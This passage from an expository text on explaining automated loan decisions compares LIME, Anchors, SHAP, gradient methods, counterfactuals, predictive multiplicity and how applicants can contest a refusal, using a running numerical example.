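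The choice of σ can greatly change the explanation. In the loan case, the altered copies are the other three rows of the table, and the surrogate is a starting value plus one number for each adverse fact. A very wide neighbourhood gives all four rows the same weight, and the best fit is −0.275 for debt and −0.225 for short employment. A very narrow one gives the most weight to the applicant's own row, less to the rows that differ from it by one fact, and almost none to the remaining row. The numbers then approach −0.40 for debt and −0.35 for short employment.

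| Adverse facts | Network | Surrogate, wide neighbourhood | Surrogate, narrow neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| High debt alone | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Short employment alone | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The wide surrogate wrongly implies that high debt alone would lead to refusal, since 0.49 is below the line. The narrow one is right about everyone close to this applicant but greatly overrates a person with neither problem. No weighted sum fits all four rows, because the effect of debt depends on employment. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a network's output is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the altered copies and showing it to the user. It seems a reviewer should get at least that estimate and the width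 of the neighbourhood. Random sampling adds further uncertainty, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post showed that the classifier was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". On websites about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. In another test, they deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned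 snow. The students could recognize the fault because the snow was visible and they knew it doesn't make a dog a wolf. An officer who sees "postcode" in an explanation can recognize a fault in the same way. But LIME can only report the parts of an input that somebody has chosen to switch on and off. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no list of image patches could explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro".

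### A rule for one decision

A list of weights does not tell the reader which other cases it applies to. Two years later, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed giving a rule instead. A rule A is an anchor for case x if A is true of x and

P(f(z) = f(x) | A is true of z) ≥ τ

If the facts in the rule stay fixed and everything else varies, the network still gives the same decision with a probability of at least τ, which the team set at 0.95. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one fact at a time. At each step, it estimates how often each candidate rule preserves the decision, concentrates its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and keeps the best ten to extend further. Among the rules that qualify, it prefers the one with the widest coverage, which is the one that applies to the most other cases.

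"High debt and short employment" is an anchor for the refused borrower. "High debt" alone normally is not, because the network approves people with high debt and long employment. But whether a rule is an anchor depends on the lender's sample. If 96 of every 100 applicants in it had short employment, nearly all the variations would too, and "high debt" would pass the 0.95 test by itself. The applicant would then not learn that longer employment would have led to approval.

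When Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model of loans from the website Lending Club, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or below, which led the model to predict a bad loan. They also asked 26 students to predict what various models would do with new cases, and to answer "I don't know" if they were unsure. After one explanation of a model that predicted incomes, students who saw an anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 68.3% for those who saw LIME weights, but they made predictions for only 43.1% of cases, compared with 89.2%. After a second explanation, the anchor group no longer had an advantage in precision, at 87.4% compared with 89.9%. For a model of reoffending, precision was about equal after one explanation, at 97.8% with anchors and 98.1% with LIME, but after a second it was 95.8% with anchors and 72.9% with LIME.

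Anchors are least useful for borderline cases, which are also the cases where a loan officer most needs help. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his race, sex and country. Nearly any change would have altered the prediction, so the rule was little more than a description of the man.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

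An attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed. The most common way of calculating one comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team fairly among players who each contribute more or less depending on who else is playing. To apply this to a network, treat the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings. The attribution of input i is

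φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs. The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in score from adding i to S. The formula therefore averages the change from adding i over every order in which the inputs can be added one by one.

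Two facts can come in only two orders. If high debt comes first, it lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.55, a change of −0.15. If it comes after short employment, it lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.20, a change of −0.40. Its attribution is the average of these changes, −0.275. For short employment, the changes are −0.10 and −0.35, which average −0.225. Together, the two attributions account for the whole fall of 0.50.

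In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named these attributions SHAP values and proved that they are the only ones with three properties: the attributions add up to the score, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. Calculating SHAP values exactly requires every combination of inputs, so Lundberg and Lee also developed approximations. One uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights that make it produce Shapley values.

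These properties make the division fair in a precise sense, but the division doesn't describe how the network behaves. The two numbers don't show that neither problem alone would have caused refusal. An officer who reads −0.275 for debt might subtract 0.275 from 0.70, get 0.425, and conclude that debt alone was enough. That conclusion would be correct for a second network in which the facts didn't interact.

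| Adverse facts | Lender's network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| High debt alone | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| Short employment alone | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two networks have identical attributions for this applicant. If the applicant paid off the debt, the lender's network would approve the loan at 0.60, but the second network would still refuse it at 0.475.

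The attributions also depend on the baseline, which is the case the method compares the applicant with. Here it was somebody with neither problem. If the lender instead compares the applicant with people who are also new in their jobs but have little debt, debt gets −0.40 and employment gets zero. If it compares the applicant with people who are also in debt but have been in their jobs for a long time, debt gets zero and employment gets −0.35. Each result is correct for its baseline. A lender that must name its main reason could therefore pick the baseline that produces the reason it prefers, so it should have to state which one it used.

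A further problem is that, when inputs are correlated, the attributions depend on how the method handles inputs outside the group S. It can replace them with values drawn at random from other applicants, or estimate them from the inputs in S. Suppose a network looks only at debt and gives 0.20 if it is high and 0.70 if it is low. Half of all applicants have high debt, and they are the only applicants who live in a particular postcode, which they all share. The average score is 0.45, so an applicant with high debt is 0.25 below average. Random replacement attributes −0.25 to debt and nothing to the postcode. Estimation attributes −0.125 to each, because the debt can be worked out from the postcode.

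A regulator who wants to know whether the network uses postcodes should prefer random replacement here, since estimation attributes influence to an input that the network ignores. But random replacement also tests the network on people who do not exist, such as heavy debtors in the postcode without debt. The training data contained no such people, so the network's scores for them may mean little. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by estimation, but several of their approximations assume that inputs are independent, which amounts to random replacement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the inputs really are independent. They conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

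Correlation can even make the main reason depend on chance. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, the model may learn to rely on either one, depending on the random numbers it started from. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable rankings of this kind in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable when the developers retrain it, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. This is because equally good models can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders, so a complete ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one to the next.

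Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and report any ties. This suits a general report on which inputs matter for lending, but it fits a single refusal less well, since only one network refused the loan and European law concerns the procedure the company actually applied. The lender could also use the average of the retrained models to make the decision. Otherwise, it should at least check whether its stated reason survives retraining, because an applicant can fairly object to a reason that would have been different with another random start.

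### Gradients for images and text

An image may have a million inputs, so trying combinations of them is slow. For a neural network, it is quicker to calculate the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how the score S would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input x. The algorithm that trains the network already does this kind of calculation for each weight, and the same method works for inputs. For an image, the gradient has a number for every pixel, which software can display as a bright or dark spot on a saliency map. A language network turns each word into a list of numbers, so adding up the attributions for those numbers gives the word's attribution. These methods need access to the inside of the network, which an outside investigator may not have.

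A gradient describes only tiny changes. If a feature has already pushed the score close to its maximum, more of it makes no difference, and its gradient is near zero although it may have decided the case. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

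As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes gradually from the baseline to the actual picture.

The loan case shows how much the two can differ. Let d be debt and e be employment, each running from 0 (no problem) to 1 (the applicant's situation). The score 0.70 − 0.15d − 0.10e − 0.25de then reproduces all four rows of the table. The gradient at the applicant's position is −0.40 for debt and −0.35 for employment, the same as LIME gives with a very narrow neighbourhood. The integrated gradients are −0.275 for debt and −0.225 for employment, the same as the Shapley values.

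Other variants are meant to produce clearer pictures. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. Grad-CAM takes its gradient at a late layer and gives a coarser map. For years researchers judged such maps largely by whether they looked right.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map with the original at each stage. Random weights contain no information about birds, so a map explaining why the network classified an image as a bird should change. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training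 images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Shuffling left no real relation between image and label for the network to learn.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same map however many layers the team randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network. With integrated gradients, whether a pixel counted for or against the label soon bore no relation to the original map, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so a person could easily have taken the picture for a real explanation.

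*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of this test depends on the task. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network's weights are. The paper's experiments therefore used images with several objects and networks trained to label only one of them. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for a random network looked different. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful on other tasks.

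Researchers sometimes read too much into passing this test, since a map could change with the network's weights and still be wrong about which regions mattered. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of the picture contributes. It reports that the classifier's maps change when its weights do, and suggests on that basis that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees". Testing whether the maps are right requires a network whose reasons are already known, and nobody knows them for a lender's network. Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a test of LIME on simple text classifiers that used at most ten words per case, and LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered.

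### Disagreement between methods

When there is no known correct explanation to check against, a data scientist might run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one of them said the methods often disagreed. One recalled a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The data scientist felt able to trust the decision given the first explanation but not the second.

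Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. For a network that predicted reoffending from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 facts each. The methods disagreed most on text. When they explained how a network sorted news items by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement varied with the size of the parts being ranked. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP on large patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels.

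Some of this disagreement is harmless. Plain gradients and integrated gradients consistently disagreed, for example, and as the loan case shows, they measure different things. But people do not choose between methods on that basis. When the team showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. A lender could run all six methods and report whichever explanation it found most convenient.

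One response is to train the network so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This spares the lender the embarrassment of conflicting explanations, and it may produce a network with simpler behaviour. But the methods can agree and all be wrong, particularly if they share an assumption, such as that the inputs are independent.

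### What an attribution does not tell the reader

People usually want an attribution so they can predict how the network behaves. An applicant wants to know whether more income would help, and a regulator wants to know whether the network responds to postcodes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be useless for such questions. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect.

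Suppose a user reads the attribution and decides whether the network does or does not respond to a certain input. Call the chance of correctly detecting a response the sensitivity, and the chance of correctly finding none the specificity. Taking the worst case over all networks of the kind in question, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin would work as well as reading the attribution. If a way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to catch 80% of the networks that respond to postcodes, it must wrongly flag some network that ignores them at least 80% of the time.

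The proof constructs two networks that behave differently near the applicant but have the same attribution. This is possible because the attribution also depends on how the network behaves far away, at the baseline, so one can adjust the distant behaviour until the totals match. The lender's network and the second network are a small example, since they share their attributions but differ on whether paying off the debt would help. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to allow this adjustment, such as ordinary neural networks. It does not apply if the model is known to be a plain weighted sum.

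To test whether these failures are limited to worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues examined networks that were not built to deceive. They used eight standard datasets of tables and images, trained ten networks on each and took 20 cases. They then moved one input at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction to move an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was about as good as guessing on images.

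SHAP was designed to divide the difference between an output and a baseline among the inputs, not to predict the effect of changing an input, but people use it for both. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on how well the treatment worked. Gilpin and colleagues had already listed "How could the output be changed?" among the questions that this family of methods leaves unanswered.

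Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the network about that directly, for example by resubmitting the application with many different postcodes. In the loan example, the officer learns more from the four scores than from any of the attributions, including that either improvement would have been enough. Counterfactual methods, which find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, follow the same principle.

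### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her first argument was about fidelity. An explanation that matched the model on every case would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about one in ten, and the person reading it cannot tell whether their own case is one of the errors. A readable model avoids this problem because people read the actual procedure that makes the decision.

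Her second point is that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so. When many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her best-known example predicts that three groups of defendants will be arrested again: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial program. Her team also built a readable model of loan default for a 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO, and its accuracy was close to that of opaque models. She therefore wants anyone who uses an opaque model for such decisions to show first that no readable one performs as well.

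Craven and Shavlik's results from the 1990s are less favourable. The trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data were 3.0 to 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks, though most of the datasets were small (the heart-disease set had only 303 patients) and newer algorithms find better trees. The results also suggest a compromise, because TREPAN's trees were only 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than the networks they imitated. If a lender made its decisions with such a tree, the tree's fidelity to the network would no longer matter. The lender would know the loss of accuracy, at most 30 extra mistakes in every 1,000 applications if lending resembled these tasks, and could weigh it against the benefit of being able to state its real reasons.

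Rudin's case is strong for tables of facts such as loan applications. Górski notes that financial institutions often prefer simple models that their staff can work with. A common choice is logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. It might miss the interaction between debt and employment, but a lender can add a term for that. In the loan case, a model that starts at 0.70 and subtracts 0.15 for high debt, 0.10 for short employment, and a further 0.25 for both gives the same scores as the network, and an officer can check it by hand. Nobody could check a model with hundreds of terms this way, so it would not be readable in practice.

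A readable model can still use unjustified rules. The reoffending rules use age and sex, which many people would reject as grounds for keeping someone in jail. The advantage of a readable model is that anyone can see this and object.

No readable model is competitive on images, speech or open-ended text. Ribeiro and colleagues observed in *Anchors* that almost no readable system of rules suits images or text, because there are too many inputs. A single pixel means nothing, and a rule combining thousands of them would be no easier to follow than a network. Language models have widened the performance gap between readable models and neural networks. Researchers have tried to make part of the process readable, for example with networks that first recognise named concepts and then base the decision on them.

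A lender can also use a network only to extract the applicant's income, debts and time in the job from payslips and bank statements, and then make the decision with a short published rule. The network would remain opaque, but its errors would appear as wrong facts, which the applicant and the officer can check against the documents.

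## Finding evidence that would overturn a decision

Removing either the high debt or the short employment would have been enough for the lender to approve the refused applicant, with scores of 0.60 and 0.55 respectively. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such statements, called counterfactuals, to anyone who asks about an automated decision. In the paper's example, a borrower with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

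Anyone with access to the network can easily check a counterfactual by entering the changed input and looking at the result. It is much less clear whether counterfactuals help people recognise a wrong decision, because some change to the input would have reversed almost any refusal, right or wrong.

### Searching for a small change

With many facts in a file, the lender needs an algorithm to find a suitable change. Wachter and colleagues run the training procedure in reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input. They look for an altered application x′ that minimises

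λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the network, y′ is the score the applicant needs, x is the real application, and d is the distance between the two applications. The algorithm raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much applicants typically differ on fact k. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when applicants vary widely on that fact. Adding up absolute differences rather than their squares tends to leave most facts unchanged, which keeps the statement short.

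The choice of distance can determine whether the answer makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With an unweighted squared distance, the algorithm produced a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With a weighted distance, it kept the grade averages the same and changed the test scores.

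The counterfactuals for the two black students also changed their race to white, which is evidence that their predictions depended on race. The other three counterfactuals did not change race, but those students' predictions could still have depended on it, because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts that a decision depends on.

In the loan case, too, the result depends on how distance is measured. Suppose debt and employment each run from 1 (the applicant's situation) to 0 (no problem), using the formula from the discussion of gradients. The score passes 0.50 if the applicant removes just over 75% of the debt problem or about 86% of the employment problem, so an unweighted search reports debt. If applicants vary twice as much in employment as in debt, weighting the distance by that variation halves the employment change to 43%, and the search reports employment. Both counterfactuals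 are true of the network, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several.

### Recourse and contestability

Someone who accepts a loan refusal may want to know how to get a loan next time, which researchers call recourse. Someone who thinks the refusal was wrong needs contestability, because they want grounds for challenging it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as looking forward and contestability as looking back.

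One counterfactual will rarely serve as both advice and grounds for a complaint. An applicant told "You would have been approved with longer employment" can wait and reapply. "You would have been approved if you were white" gives the applicant nothing to act on, but it is strong grounds for a complaint.

A counterfactual can fail even as advice. By the time the applicant has been in the job long enough, the lender may have replaced the network. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set period. They also warn that changing one fact can change others, as when someone raises their income by changing careers. A change may also improve the score without making the person any more likely to repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, expect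 recourse to change both, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it.

### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues think researchers have neglected contestability largely because nobody had defined it precisely. They distinguish three decisions about the same applicant:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve if y = 1, where y = 1 means that this person would in fact repay.
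- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ. Here p(x) is the true probability that a person with facts x repays, and τ is the lender's line, 0.50.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the network's estimate and x̃ is the set of facts in the file.

"Correct" here means correct by the lender's own standard, which people may still find objectionable. If 20 in every 100 people with high debt and short employment repay, the network's estimate of 0.20 is accurate. Refusing all 100 is then epistemically correct, but normatively wrong for the 20 who would have repaid. A lender that goes by probabilities accepts these errors in advance. To overturn a refusal, an applicant needs evidence that distinguishes them from the 80 who would not repay.

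Freiesleben and colleagues rank what a challenge can establish, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about what this person would do |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given this person's true facts |
| Somewhere contestability | The network would decide wrongly about someone with similar facts |
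| Somewhere inaccuracy | The network's estimate is wrong for someone with similar facts, though every decision may be right |

Only the upper two levels give the lender a sufficient reason to reverse the refusal.

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Explanations sometimes reveal behaviour that looks absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit data. The tree rejected a person's request to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one case, also showed that asking for more helped. This seems to give the applicant strong grounds to contest the refusal.

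It shows only that the tree makes a mistake somewhere nearby. If near-identical applications deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the wrong one could be the approval at 1,382. Mistakes are also unsurprising in this tree, which decided about 68% of test cases correctly, when approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which finds a rule that keeps the decision the same. They combine each method with a rule of thumb that people use to judge decisions, and assume that the rule of thumb is sound. In their artificial example, each person is described by one number x between 0 and 1, which is their true chance of repaying. The model wrongly estimates this chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, and it approves anyone whose estimated chance is above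 0.5.

| Method and rule of thumb | What looks wrong | Why the person's own decision is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: similar people deserve the same decision | The model refuses a person at x = 0.20 but would approve them at 0.26 | The true chance is 0.20, so the refusal is right and the approval at 0.26 is the mistake |
| LIME: a higher x should help | For a person at x = 0.60, a higher x lowers the estimate | The estimate of 0.80 is too high, but the true chance is 0.60, so approval is right |
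| Anchors: an x below 0.5 is sufficient reason to refuse | The rule "x is between 0.26 and 0.74" guarantees approval | The person is at x = 0.55, where approval is right |

Rules of thumb, such as that similar applicants should get similar decisions, can also be wrong. An applicant aged 17 may be almost identical to one aged 18, but only the older one can legally sign the contract.

The proofs show that a decision can be correct even if its explanation is strange, but a strange explanation can still be evidence against the decision. An officer who learns that the applicant would have got the loan by asking for 38 more should trust the refusal less. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such a conflict can be a starting point for a challenge, but they look for three other kinds of evidence to overturn the decision.

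### Equally good models that disagree

Retraining can change a network's decision about an applicant, just as it can change the main reason, while leaving accuracy almost the same. Marx, Calmon and Ustun named this phenomenon in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) and measured it in COMPAS data on reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one made the opposite prediction for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so more accurate models can disagree about fewer people. For example, if the best model errs in 10% of cases and a rival in 11%, they can disagree in at most 21%.

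For a single applicant, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose the conflict ratio:

c = min(n₁, n₀) / N

Of N equally good models, n₁ would approve the applicant and n₀ would refuse. The ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. To obtain the models, a developer retrains with different settings on resampled versions of the data and keeps those that are nearly as accurate as the best. Resampling improved the estimate in an artificial test where half the cases were impossible to classify and so had a true ratio of 0.5. For these cases, 10,000 models trained on the same data gave ratios that were much too low, while 200 models trained on resampled data came close.

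If the lender trains 200 such networks and 80 of them would approve the refused applicant, the conflict ratio is 0.40. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the 200 are representative of the networks the lender could have trained, a network drawn at random from all of those has at least a 40% chance of deciding this case wrongly. This is because either the 120 refusals or the 80 approvals are wrong, depending on which decision is epistemically correct.

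They hold that such a conflict can be enough to overturn the decision, unless the lender has good reason to think its own network is better than the others. That claim goes further than the proof, because the 40% applies to a randomly drawn network and not to this refusal. If refusal is correct, the lender's network is among the 120 that got it right. The conflict does show that the score alone is poor support for the refusal, and it would be more fitting for the officer to decide the case on other evidence.

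Agreement among models does not prove that a refusal is right either. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, a 2025 study of predictions about patients, points out that models can agree on a wrong answer because they share a bias. The welfare networks that Steging's team trained would probably have agreed on the wrong answer for many applicants who failed only a condition that all the networks had missed.

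Models may also conflict less often than the COMPAS figures suggest, since Marx and colleagues searched for the models that disagreed most. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that many equally good models can make largely the same predictions. This kind of evidence doesn't help the applicant if nearly all 200 of the lender's networks refuse them.

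### A wrong fact in the file

Suppose the lender mistook a change in the employer's name for a new job, so the file shows that the applicant started work two months ago. Payslips show that the applicant has worked there for six years. Correcting the record leaves high debt as the only adverse fact and raises the network's score to 0.55, so the lender should approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof of this assumes that the network decides correctly when its facts are right, which a lender that relies on the network can hardly dispute.

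This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but a counterfactual may not lead the applicant to it. Someone who has been in the same job for six years would suspect an error if told "You would have been approved with longer employment", but not if told "You would have been approved with lower debt", which is equally true. Huang and Grote make the same point with an invented mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that the bank should simply show her its record and ask whether it is right.

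Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help people find errors in the data held about them, because a company may hold tens of thousands of items about a person without saying which affected the decision. This argument is reasonable for very large files, but a lender that uses 20 facts can print them all on one page and mark the ones whose correction would change the result.

### Evidence the network never saw

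Now suppose the file is accurate, but the applicant has just qualified as a doctor and has a permanent contract with a hospital. The network has no input for either fact. Of all people with high debt and short employment, 20 in 100 repay, but among those with such a contract, 90 in 100 might. The refusal was correct given the network's inputs, but is wrong once these facts are considered.

Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which holds that beliefs should rest on all available evidence. They also prove that an ideal predictor makes, on average, no more normatively wrong decisions with extra facts than without them, at least with a decision cutoff of 0.50. Some errors can't be corrected with extra evidence. For example, someone who will win the lottery next year would repay a loan, but nothing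 they could submit today would show it.

In practice, the figure of 90 in 100 is hard to estimate, because the lender has no model that takes hospital contracts into account and may have lent to few new doctors. The applicant therefore has to argue that the contract makes repayment likely, and the officer has to judge the argument. Applicants will also tend to submit only evidence that favours them, whereas the proof assumes that the predictor has the extra facts for everyone. So the officer should ask for related facts that might count against the applicant, such as whether the contract has a probation period.

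### What is enough to demand a review

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and their definition requires only the first. Much of their apparent disagreement with Freiesleben and colleagues comes from this distinction. The applicant who would have been approved for 38 more has a good claim to a review but might still lose that review.

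They differ in substance on discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections and consider only whether the lender has misjudged the applicant. Huang and Grote hold that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough by itself to overturn a decision. That seems right, because the wrong is that the decision depended on race, however suitable the candidate was, so the argument that the mistake might be in a neighbouring case does not apply.

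A counterfactual may not provide all the evidence needed to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote discuss a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have secured him an interview, but to overturn the rejection he would also need to show that the disorder had affected his result and was irrelevant to the work.

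They also disagree about the decision-maker's motives. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and therefore wants to correct its errors. Huang and Grote expect that some institutions would prefer people not to find their errors. Such a lender could report the counterfactual about debt and leave out an equally true one about race. Huang and Grote therefore let people rely on any counterfactual that holds, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

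Looking for discrimination this way can take many tests. Changing only an applicant's race or only their sex might not reverse a rejection, even though changing both would. With ten suspect features and one alternative value for each, there are 1,023 combinations to try.

Counterfactuals can also help people find evidence that would overturn a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual that the prediction depends on his diet, presumably because vegans often lack iron. Since he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, he can argue that this pattern does not apply to him. But thalassaemia can itself cause fatigue, so his argument may fail, and few patients could tell whether it does without help.

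Despite their differences, both teams think a counterfactual chosen by the lender is not enough. They want people to be able to check their own data and query the model themselves a limited number of times. Huang and Grote would add a case worker who knows the model and the field. With such access, the refused borrower could test whether the postcode mattered without waiting for a regulator.

### The cost of access and review

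Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes making such queries a legal right, beyond what European law arguably already gives people. Stewart surveyed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Of the cases that had ended, claimants won 101 of 109 when they had at least some access to evidence and 1 of 11 when they had none. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reached the courts, so it does not establish that access wins cases. Stewart's coding of access may also widen the gap, because borderline claimants counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. Claimants lost all six cases against online platforms despite having full access, because American law shields platforms from liability.

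A lender that gives counterfactuals risks letting outsiders use them to copy its network. Counterfactuals are especially useful for copying because each one lies close to the line between approval and refusal. The review *SoK* (2026) describes an attack on a standard dataset that used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. Other attacks have recovered decision trees exactly. A limit of ten queries per applicant would not stop 100 applicants from pooling their answers. The answers may also expose information about the people in the training data, and applicants who know what the network responds to can change their circumstances to suit it. Huang and Grote note that this is easier for people who are already well off. A lender that decides by a published rule has no model to protect, though applicants can still try to game the rule.

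To test for conflicting models, the lender can train its 200 networks once for each version of its system and run every applicant through them, which takes less computation than training new networks for each applicant. It also has to keep old versions, because a counterfactual must come from the network that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues leave open who should pay for such a service.

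New evidence is more expensive to handle because someone has to read it. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender cannot afford to support challenges, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. They consider new evidence especially important when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the case. If a lender saved money by accepting new evidence only from applicants with a high conflict ratio, it could shut out the new doctor. Nearly all the retrained networks might agree on the refusal, since none of them has any information about the hospital contract.

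## Reading reasons from a network's internal activity

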